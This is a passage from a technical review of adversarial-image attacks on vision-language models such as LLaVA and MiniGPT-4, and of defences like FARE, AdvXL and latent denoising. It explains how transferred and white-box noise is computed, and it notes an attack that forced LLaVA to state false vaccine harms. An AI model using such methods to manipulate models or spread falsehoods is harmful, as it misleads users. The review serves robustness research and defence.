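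SHALE's noise evidently had a much weaker effect than Dysca's. In SHALE's discriminative test, the five models lost only 14% to 24% of their visual gain, whereas on Dysca the same five lost all of it. The attacks may have differed in strength, but neither SHALE nor Dysca's preprint states a perturbation budget. The surrogates may also have differed slightly. Dysca attacked the encoder inside InstructBLIP, while SHALE names only the encoder type and cites a later EVA-CLIP paper, so its copy may have had different weights. Point losses therefore can't be compared across the two benchmarks.

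### What the encoder's name doesn't explain

Yan and colleagues single out InternLM-XComposer2 as especially robust to adversarial noise and suggest two likely reasons. Its encoder has a different architecture from the surrogate, and its developers gave it additional visual fine-tuning. The first reason fits the scores well. The second may be true, but the comparison with the earlier InternLM-XComposer can't confirm it, because the language model changed as well as the encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also has a CLIP ViT-L encoder, lost 2.1 points in the discriminative test and 2.5 in the generative one, while InternLM-XComposer2 lost 1.7 and 3.0. InternLM-XComposer2's result is therefore roughly what a different encoder alone would produce.

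Models with nominally the same encoder can also react very differently. Dysca lists CLIP ViT-L as the encoder for seven of SHALE's models, and their generative losses range from 2.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 24.2 for Phi-3-Vision, which is nearly the full range in SHALE.

Phi-3-Vision had the strangest results. In the generative test it lost as much as the models with the surrogate's encoder, but it lost only 3.2 points in the discriminative test and 3.6 on Dysca. If the noise had badly damaged its features, the discriminative scores should have dropped sharply too. The damage may be slight but enough to cause errors in a long reply, or something may have gone wrong in generating or judging the replies. We can't tell which from the published scores.

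Adversarial noise also affected two versions of InternVL3 differently in the generative test, where the 8B version lost 1.2 points and the 14B version lost 10.5. In the discriminative test, they lost 1.3 and 1.5. Both lost less than 3 points to style changes and to corruption, so the 9-point gap probably isn't ordinary variation in the judge's verdicts. If the two versions share an encoder, the difference must come from the language model or from training.

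*Dysca* lists the same encoder and language model for MiniGPT-v2 as for one version of MiniGPT-4, but under adversarial noise MiniGPT-v2 lost 1.8 points and that version of MiniGPT-4 lost 23.1. Either the two encoders have different weights, the models received different pixels, or the later parts of MiniGPT-v2 handle the damaged features better.

A plausible explanation is that the models receive different pixels from the same picture, though neither benchmark tested this. Dysca's pictures are 1,024 pixels wide, and every model resizes them to suit its encoder. Suppose another model has the same patch size as InstructBLIP but takes pictures 448 pixels wide instead of 224. Each patch then covers a quarter as much of the picture, and the noise inside it is stretched. PGD chose each noise value to suit the encoder's weight at that position and the layers that follow. Stretching pairs the values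 with different weights, so much of their combined effect cancels out, as it does with random noise. A simple test would be to resize the adversarial pictures to 224 pixels and back again before giving them to MiniGPT-v2, or to compute new noise at MiniGPT-v2's own input size.

The connector may also explain some of the difference. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both use a Q-Former, so the models in Dysca that share an encoder often share a type of connector too. Perhaps the Q-Former makes the damage worse. But an attack through the encoder also severely degrades LLaVA-1.5, which uses a simple MLP, so a simple connector doesn't by itself protect a model.

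### Noise that transfers and noise that doesn't

The choice of surrogate encoder affects which models look robust. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, tested this by computing noise on three versions of CLIP ViT-L and giving the pictures to models with various encoders. Their attack uses only the encoder's weights. It lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and the noised picture, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

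$$\min_{\delta} \; \cos\big(e(x + \delta),\, e(x)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon$$

Two of the three versions of CLIP, called TeCoA and FARE, are robust encoders. The scores below are for captions of MSCOCO photographs, measured with CIDEr, where higher is better. The budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others:

| Noise computed on | LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
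|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

MiniGPT-4 kept more than half its score under noise generated with ordinary CLIP, but less than a tenth under noise generated with FARE. Switching from CLIP to FARE also raised Qwen-VL's loss from 5% to 27%. Dysca and SHALE each generated noise with a single surrogate model, so their rankings might look quite different with another one.

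Mei and colleagues offer an explanation for why noise computed on robust encoders works against other encoders. Noise computed on ordinary CLIP can exploit weaknesses specific to CLIP, so it may not affect another encoder. A robust encoder is largely unaffected by such noise, so an attack on it has to alter the features more deeply. When the researchers tracked CLIP's features during the attacks, noise computed on FARE, a robust encoder, shifted them strongly and early. Noise computed on CLIP barely moved FARE's features.

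Large encoders worked less well as surrogates. When Mei and colleagues computed noise on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, it had little effect on other models. They suggest that these encoders have developed more specialised features, but didn't test that explanation.

The results also suggest that further training can protect an encoder from transferred noise. TeCoA and FARE differ from CLIP only in their weights, yet noise from CLIP barely harmed them. They were trained to resist noise, however, so mPLUG-Owl2 may be a better example. *Dysca* lists its encoder as CLIP ViT-L, while Mei and colleagues treat it as a separate encoder. If both descriptions are right, the encoder is CLIP ViT-L with changed weights. Noise computed on the original weights cut LLaVA-1.5's score by 97%, but cut mPLUG-Owl2's by only 6%, even with twice the budget. Fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable explanation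 for some of the robustness in SHALE, although InternLM-XComposer2's results can be explained without it.

### Attacks through a model's own encoder

Transferred noise did little to mPLUG-Owl2, but the model isn't hard to attack. Mei and colleagues also report attacks on mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4 that apparently used each model's own encoder:

| CIDEr, clean → noised | Noise from CLIP, 16/255 | Noise from own encoder, 8/255 |
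|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 → 55.2 (−43%) | 94.0 → 10.0 (−89%) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 → 124.9 (−6%) | 139.2 → 40.4 (−71%) |

The paper's text gives second-column results of 13.7 for MiniGPT-4 and 65.1 for mPLUG-Owl2, which differ from those in its table. Even using the text's figures, mPLUG-Owl2 lost 53%, about nine times as much as with transferred noise at twice the budget.

LLaVA-1.5-7B looked robust in Dysca and SHALE's generative test, where adversarial noise lowered its scores by 1.7 and 2.5 points, because that noise was meant for another encoder. When the noise targeted its own CLIP encoder, a budget of 4/255 cut its CIDEr from 115.5 to 7.1, and even 2/255 cut it to 10.8.

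Mei and colleagues also offer a proof that damage to the features reaches the language model. For a linear connector with matrix $W$, they show that

$$\lVert \Delta H_v \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta Z_v \rVert$$

where $\Delta Z_v$ is the change in the encoder's features, $\Delta H_v$ is the change in the visual tokens, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can shrink a vector. As long as that factor is above zero, the connector can't remove the change completely. The guarantee is limited. The factor may be very small, and a change in the visual tokens need not change the reply. It covers the linear connector of the original LLaVA but not the MLP in LLaVA-1.5. It also doesn't cover a Q-Former, which discards part of its input. The collapse of the BLIP-2 models on Dysca is better evidence that a Q-Former doesn't filter out the noise.

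The damage also depends on which of the encoder's outputs the noise targets. CLIP produces patch vectors and a class token, a single vector that summarises the picture, but LLaVA's language model receives only the patch vectors. At 4/255, noise aimed at the class token lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr to 25.5, compared with 7.1 for noise aimed at the patch vectors and 10.5 for noise aimed at both. The choice of distance measure had a larger effect. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score fell only to 39.6. The model, encoder and budget were the same in every case, so a tester who picked the wrong loss would have judged LLaVA-1.5 several times as robust.

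These attacks also lowered POPE scores. With a budget of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 fell from 84.5% to 42.8%, and Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack could increase hallucination. The F1 points mainly to missed objects. With equal numbers of present and absent objects,

$$F1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + F}$$

where $R$ is the share of present objects the model confirms and $F$ is the share of absent ones. For an F1 of 42.8%, $R$ must lie between 27% and 54%, whatever the value of $F$. The model therefore missed at least 46% of the objects in the pictures, compared with at most 27% before the attack. It may have invented more objects too, but the F1 can't show that. OpenFlamingo, another model with a CLIP encoder, fell only from 65.7% to 59.6%, although its captions were ruined. A score near 60% is also within reach of a model that ignores the picture and usually answers "yes".

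### Encoder, resolution and language model under white-box attack

Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one part. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) compared models that differed in only one part. Most used the language model Vicuna-7B. The researchers ran white-box attacks on each model and scored it on 1,000 examples from each of six captioning and question-answering datasets.

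Besides CLIP and SigLIP, they tested DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. These are the CIDEr scores for MSCOCO captions under their strongest attack, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Encoder and input width | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.4 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
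| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.0 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | 104.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 101.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

At 4/255, CLIP and SigLIP held up better than DINOv2 and the ImageNet encoder. At 8/255, every encoder had collapsed, and the differences between them were small compared with the loss. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP did better at 4/255 because they were trained on a much wider range of internet images. But those two were also trained on captions, unlike the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image variety.

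Higher input resolution made models more vulnerable to adversarial noise at a strength of 4/255. One plausible reason is that the attacker has more pixel values to change. A 384×384 image has 2.9 times as many as a 224×224 image. At 8/255, however, the 336-pixel version of CLIP did better than the 224-pixel version, so the ranking depends on the noise strength.

Some of these figures probably reflect weak attacks instead of robust models. For CLIP at 336 pixels, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the score from 12.5 to 13.9. Any noise allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so an attack that always found the most damaging noise would never produce a higher score with the larger budget. The 87.1 for CLIP at 4/255 is also doubtful, because Mei and colleagues brought LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also has a CLIP ViT-L encoder, down to 10.8 with half that budget.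 The models aren't identical, but a difference this large suggests that APGD failed to find much more damaging noise.

A single-step attack would have been even more misleading. At 8/255, CLIP at 224 pixels still scored 94.2 after one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, but 13.4 after 100 steps of ordinary PGD and 6.3 with APGD.

A larger language model made no consistent difference. With a budget of 8/255, the caption score fell from 119.0 to 12.5 with Vicuna-7B and from 123.7 to 7.0 with Vicuna-13B. On the general questions in VQAv2, the larger model was more accurate after the attack, at 33.6% against 26.7%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that once the encoder's features are wrong, a bigger language model can't interpret them any better. Their results for the other two budgets can't be used for this comparison, because the tables repeat many of the smaller model's scores in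 the larger model's rows.

A second encoder gave limited protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined DINOv2 with either CLIP or SigLIP and attacked only the picture that DINOv2 received, while the other encoder received the clean picture. At 8/255, the score for the combination with CLIP fell from 113.8 to 6.0, as bad as attacking a model that has only CLIP. The score for the combination with SigLIP fell from 125.9 to 25.2. In both cases the language model had the clean features but didn't rely on them enough to ignore the damaged ones. The setup is artificial, since both encoders would normally receive the same noised picture. The noise might then disturb the second encoder as well, or an attacker might find it harder to compute noise that works through two different resizing steps.

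White-box attacks on the whole model tune the noise to one request, so it can lose much of its effect when the request changes. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a random string of characters before the captioning request, LLaVA-7B's score on the same adversarial pictures rose from 12.5 to 94.6. They didn't compute new noise for the new request, so the result doesn't show how well the model would withstand a fresh attack. Mei and colleagues found a similar effect across tasks. APGD noise computed for VQAv2 questions left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a caption score of 58.5, while noise computed for captions left it with 13.1. Noise aimed at the encoder doesn't depend on the task, and it left the caption score at 7.1. It was less effective on VQAv2, where it lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 38.4%, while noise computed for that task lowered it to 25.3%.

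### What a fair comparison requires

Resistance to transferred noise matters in practice when an attacker doesn't know which model will process the image or can't obtain its weights. But this resistance depends on both the surrogate encoder and the target encoder. To compare the architectures' own robustness, a tester would have to attack each model through its own encoder with the same budget.

To make such a test fair, testers should apply the budget to the original picture, before each model resizes it. Otherwise, a model with a larger input gives the attacker more values to change. The attack should target the features that the language model receives. Testers should also try several attacks and keep the lowest score for each model. For example, when LLaVA-1.5-7B used the FARE encoder, noise computed on FARE left it with a score of 48.6, but noise transferred from TeCoA left it with 25.1,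 so the first attack alone would have made the model look almost twice as robust as it was.

For hallucination, the test should count invented and missed objects separately and include both the no-image baseline and random noise of the same strength as the attack. Many verdicts in a generative test change between two runs anyway, so a comparison with random noise would show how much of the loss is due to the attack.

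The closest available comparison comes from Mei and colleagues' CIDEr caption scores at 8/255, with each model attacked through its own encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 97% of its score, OpenFlamingo 95%, MiniGPT-4 about 89%, and mPLUG-Owl2 53% or 71%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. mPLUG-Owl2 may be somewhat harder to attack, or the attack may suit its encoder less well. The gap between models is much narrower than in Dysca, where some lost 3% of their visual gain and others all of it. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, so these losses could come from invented objects, missing objects or nonsense.

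## Training and inference methods that raise resistance

Most defences start with the vision encoder, because attacks through it do a lot of damage and a larger language model doesn't reliably help. Others train the connector and language model to handle damaged features, or keep the weights fixed and change the image or the question before the model answers.

### TeCoA and FARE

For each training image, adversarial training uses the PGD attack to search for the most harmful noise within the budget, then adjusts the weights so that this noise does less harm.

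TeCoA applies this to CLIP with labelled photographs from ImageNet. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" into a vector $t_k$ for each class $k$. The encoder $\phi$ then learns to place the attacked image $z$ closest to the phrase for its true class $y$:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, t_k)}}$$

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with using such an encoder in a vision-language model. The loss depends only on ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the features of everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. Training could triple the length of an image's vector without changing the loss, but a connector trained on the original lengths would then receive unfamiliar input.

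Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original CLIP. The attack pushes the features away from CLIP's features for the clean image, and training pulls them back. The clean image is one of the permitted values of $z$, so a small loss also keeps its features close to those of the original CLIP. FARE can therefore replace CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the connector or language model. However, the loss as written covers only the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which FARE preserves only indirectly.

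Training FARE takes two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and FARE adds no computation when the model generates a reply. Schlarmann and colleagues used each defended model's own weights to compute the attacks against it, so the attacks took the defence into account. With perturbations of up to 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score for MSCOCO captions fell from 115.5 to 3.1 with ordinary CLIP, from 88.3 to 35.3 with TeCoA, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE.

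They also tried to make LLaVA produce exact sentences, including one about a person suffering severe side effects after vaccination. With ordinary CLIP, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts, even at a perturbation budget of 2/255. With the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either budget.

The robust encoders did worse on POPE's clean pictures:

| F1 in %, by encoder and training budget | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Mean |
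|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

Training with larger perturbations lowered F1 more with both methods. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does, but missed objects also lower F1, and the paper's main results don't separate them from hallucinated objects.

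### Pretraining on attacked images and captions

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan argue that staying close to CLIP's features limits how robust an encoder can become. They tried encoders from the AdvXL family, whose developers ran adversarial training on web-scale sets of images and captions. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had further adversarial training on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H did not.

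Building a vision-language model around every candidate would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues first ran a cheaper alignment test. They trained a matrix $W$ to map a robust encoder's features $\phi_r$ onto CLIP's features $\phi_c$:

$$\min_W \; 1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

Comparing the mapped features with CLIP's text vectors allows images to be classified by class name. On images attacked with a budget of 1/255, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G classified much more accurately than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

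Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with several of these encoders. The table gives average CIDEr on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
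| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The attack had full access to each model and a budget of 8/255. It ran APGD against several reference answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by about 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of accuracy. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain the gain, but it still lost more than half of its caption score. A single APGD run at the same budget overstates FARE's resistance, leaving it with a caption score of 39.0 instead of 13.0.

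There is little evidence that the alignment test predicts these results. Only three of the robust encoders it covered were included in the LLaVA comparison, and two of them, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are closely related. The AdvXLCLIP encoders, which did best, don't appear in the published alignment results.

Malik and colleagues also conclude that training on captions matters more than scale alone. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, because it includes no encoder trained on a web-scale collection without captions. ViT-B/16 differs from the AdvXL encoders in both the use of captions and the scale of the training data, and it is a smaller network.

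Their transfer tests qualify Mei and colleagues' finding that robust encoders make better surrogates. Noise computed on a LLaVA with FARE lowered the MSCOCO score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9 at 8/255. Noise computed on a LLaVA with AdvXL-H lowered it only to 111.8. FARE started from CLIP's weights, which may be why noise transfers between the two.

### Missed and invented objects with robust encoders

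For some encoders, Malik and colleagues report both F1 and accuracy on POPE's clean pictures, which together determine the two kinds of error. These are the results for the adversarial split:

| Encoder | F1 in % | Present objects missed, in % | Absent objects confirmed, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 75.4 | 34.3 | 8.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 79.3 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 79.8 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
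| AdvXL-G and CLIP together | 84.8 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

FARE's F1 is lower almost entirely because LLaVA missed more of the objects that were present. FARE barely changed how often the model confirmed absent objects. Both AdvXL models confirmed about twice as many absent objects as the FARE model did, although Malik and colleagues say that the AdvXL encoders control object hallucination much better than FARE.

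AdvXLCLIP-L reached an average F1 of 83.4%, compared with 86.4% for CLIP and 77.1% for FARE. Adversarial training of the rest of the model raised it to 84.8%. The published tables don't give accuracy for these two versions, but the F1 scores still set a lower limit on invention. POPE asks about the same present objects in every split, so the share $R$ that a model confirms should be the same in all three. The adversarially trained version scored 87.4% on the random split, which requires

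$$R \ge \frac{0.874}{2 - 0.874} = 77.6\%$$

Given that $R$, its F1 of 81.75% on the adversarial split means that it confirmed at least 12% of the absent objects, compared with 8.4% for CLIP. This model's robustness therefore also came with more invented objects on clean pictures.

Combining AdvXL-G with CLIP brought both error rates back to about CLIP's level but removed most of the robustness. With noise at 4/255, the combination's caption score on MSCOCO fell from 125.9 to 18.1, whereas the score for AdvXL-G alone fell from 110.4 to 93.2. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had given the noised picture to only one of two encoders. In this test both encoders received it, as they would in ordinary use, and the robust encoder did little to compensate for the fragile one.

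### Adversarial training of the connector and language model

Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA as a whole. PGD searched for noise that made the correct answer less likely, and training then adjusted the connector and language model to give that answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, p,\, y)\Big]$$

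Here $p$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ is the weights being trained. The training attack used three steps and a budget of 4/255. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training takes several times as much compute as usual. The compute needed to generate replies is unchanged.

With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the caption score under the strong attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and question accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. Scores on clean images fell slightly, from 96.1 to 92.1 for captions and from 51.9% to 49.4% for questions. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model lowered the attacked caption score to 35.1.

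With ordinary CLIP, the same training made nearly everything worse:

| | Usual training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean | 100.3 | 54.8 |
| Captions, single APGD attack at 4/255 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Questions, clean | 54.5 | 36.5 |
| Questions, single APGD attack at 4/255 | 14.0 | 8.4 |

Both versions scored close to zero under the stronger attack, so only the weaker attack shows the decline. Malik and colleagues suggest that training on fragile features disrupts the match between vision and language. The language model may also learn to ignore the image, since the visual tokens in training are mostly scrambled while the correct answers stay the same. Measuring a no-image baseline before and after training would test this, because the visual gain would shrink if the model had learned to ignore the image.

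### Robust encoders in fog and low contrast

An encoder that resists adversarial noise doesn't necessarily resist corruption. Malik and colleagues measured how much the MSCOCO caption score fell between the mildest and the strongest level of 15 corruptions. These are some of their results, with averages calculated from the full set:

| Fall in caption score, in % | CLIP | FARE, 4/255 | AdvXLCLIP-L |
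|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 |

Ordinary CLIP lost less performance on average than any of the three robust encoders, FARE, AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L. The paper emphasises that AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L hold up better than FARE, which is mostly true. Robust training helped with JPEG compression and, for AdvXLCLIP-L, slightly with Gaussian noise. On VQAv2 questions the losses were smaller, but fog and low contrast again hurt all three robust encoders more than CLIP. All these figures measure losses relative to the mildest corruption instead of the clean image, so they leave out any damage the mildest corruption causes.

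Low contrast may be so harmful because the training teaches the encoder to disregard small changes in pixel values, up to 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If a corruption cuts contrast to a twentieth, an outline that differed from its background by 100 steps now differs by 5, just above that limit. Fog also reduces contrast. If this explanation is right, robust encoders should also do badly on the very dark pictures that ordinary models handled well in Saxena and colleagues' test.

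### Latent denoising

For corruption, a more direct approach is to train the language model on damaged visual tokens. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, damage some of the tokens after the connector has produced them. About 10% of the tokens get random noise,

$$\tilde z_i = (1 - \tau_i)\, z_i + \tau_i\, \epsilon_i, \qquad 0 \le \tau_i \le 0.15$$

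and a learned "mask" vector replaces another 2%. The noise mostly goes to tokens from prominent parts of the picture and the masks to less important ones, because a prominent object would be hard to reconstruct with nothing left of it.

During training, the model has to restore the damaged tokens as well as predict the answer. A small extra network takes the output of a middle layer and is trained to reproduce the encoder's clean features for the corresponding patches. Additional loss terms preserve the similarities between patches while keeping the patches distinguishable. The extra network is not used after training, so it does not slow down replies.

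Parikh and colleagues tested the result on POPE pictures with corruption at its highest level. The damage was to the pixels, whereas the training had damaged only tokens:

| POPE score in % | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, usual training | 87.0 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, latent denoising | 87.7 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, usual training | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
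| Qwen2.5-VL, latent denoising | 88.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Latent denoising helped more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. It reduced the average drop in score under corruption from 6.3 points to 4.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 10.3 to 8.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, so most of the drop remained. Because each condition has only one score, we can't tell whether the models invented fewer objects or missed fewer.

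Denoising raised both models' scores on all 11 benchmarks under all four types of corruption. Small differences on any one benchmark mean little, though. For example, on the university-level questions of MMMU, the LLaVA version with latent denoising scored higher on very noisy pictures (37.3%) than on clean ones (36.2%). Parikh and colleagues tested only corruption, not adversarial noise.

### INFUSE: training for stable features

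Liu and colleagues found that averaging the features of many noised copies of a picture reduced hallucination, but this required running the encoder many times. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) moves the averaging into training. Its method, INFUSE, makes 100 copies of each picture with random patches hidden and averages the features that the connector produces from them. Training moves the features of the complete picture closer to this average and further from the features the model produced one training step earlier. It also moves the representation of the model's own reply closer to a human-corrected answer and further from hallucinated ones. A second stage trains the model to match pictures with their correct descriptions and to write those descriptions.

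Sarker and colleagues prove that stable features limit how much a disturbance can change the probability of hallucination, provided the language model's output changes smoothly with those features. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean the probability is low. For example, a model could consistently report a nonexistent cat in both the original image and its disturbed copies.

The proof also assumes that the copies keep the picture's meaning. In training, INFUSE hides 97% of the patches, which leaves about 17 in a picture with 576. That is often too few to show what the picture contains, so the average of such copies, though steady, may not describe the complete picture well.

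On AMBER, INFUSE lowered the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, and most of the reduction came in the second stage:

| AMBER's CHAIR score in % | Base model | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The share of real objects that the captions covered also rose, from 51.0% to 61.1% for LLaVA-1.5, so the models weren't just naming fewer objects. But it is unclear how much stable features contributed. Stage 1 also trains on corrected answers, and the paper doesn't report results for stage 2 without stage 1. Ordinary training on the same 2,000 corrected answers might account for much of the gain.

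The evidence on altered pictures is even weaker. Sarker and colleagues tested the LLaVA-1.5 version of INFUSE on pictures that had 30% or 60% of their patches hidden, had Gaussian noise added, or were cropped or rotated. Masking and noise did more harm than cropping and rotation, lowering accuracy on HallusionBench's paired questions and increasing hallucination on AMBER, even though the model had trained on masked pictures. They didn't run this test on the base model, so we don't know whether it would have been harmed more. A separate test on LLaVA-1.6 did include the base model, and stage 1 lowered the hallucination rate at every strength of disturbance.

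INFUSE takes only 6.2 GPU-hours to train and adds no time per reply. Sarker and colleagues didn't test it against adversarial attacks. The encoder stays frozen during training, so noise that scrambles its features would still do so, and only the connector and the last layers of the language model could compensate.

### Random noise before the encoder

Adversarial noise depends on precise pixel values, so a defender can try to disrupt it with random noise. Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to each picture before giving it to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. This takes almost no time and needs no training. Scores on attacked pictures rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, while scores on clean pictures changed little.

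Adding random noise to an attacked picture works because it brings the picture's visual tokens closer to those of the clean version, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. With a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without the noise, which left little room for improvement.

An attacker who expects random noise can prepare for it by searching for a pattern $\delta$ that works on average over many random draws $\eta_i$:

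$$\max_\delta \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x + \delta + \eta_i)$$

Malik and colleagues also tested the defence against this attack, and it still helped substantially. They caution that it doesn't protect against an attacker who adapts fully to it. The defence is therefore useful against noise prepared in advance, but it can't replace a robust encoder.

They measured the benefit on captioning and question answering but did not measure hallucination. Liu and colleagues found that a single noised copy of a clean picture increased hallucination. Random noise could therefore restore most of the caption of an attacked picture but still add a few invented objects to captions of clean ones. POPE and CHAIR scores for clean pictures with the defence on would show whether this happens.

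### Changing the question and checking the answer

Putting a random string before the request looked like a very strong defence in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test. Malik and colleagues used a stronger attack and tried putting a random string or an unrelated sentence before the request, or warning the model that the picture might be, or was, adversarially altered. None of these changes helped much when the encoder was ordinary CLIP, but they helped more when it was already robust.

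The same limit applies to checks that compare a model's replies to several wordings of a question. They can expose noise tuned to one wording, but the model must generate an extra reply for each version. Noise aimed at the encoder damages the same visual tokens regardless of the question, so the replies may agree and still be wrong.

Visual contrastive decoding and SAVER have a related weakness, because they only change how the model chooses its next word after the encoder has processed the damaged image. ORCA avoids this by querying other vision models, which the noise may not affect. However, ORCA is slow, and the attacks in its tests weren't designed to fool those other models. An attacker who knew about them could optimize the noise against them too, although noise that misleads several different models at once is harder to find.
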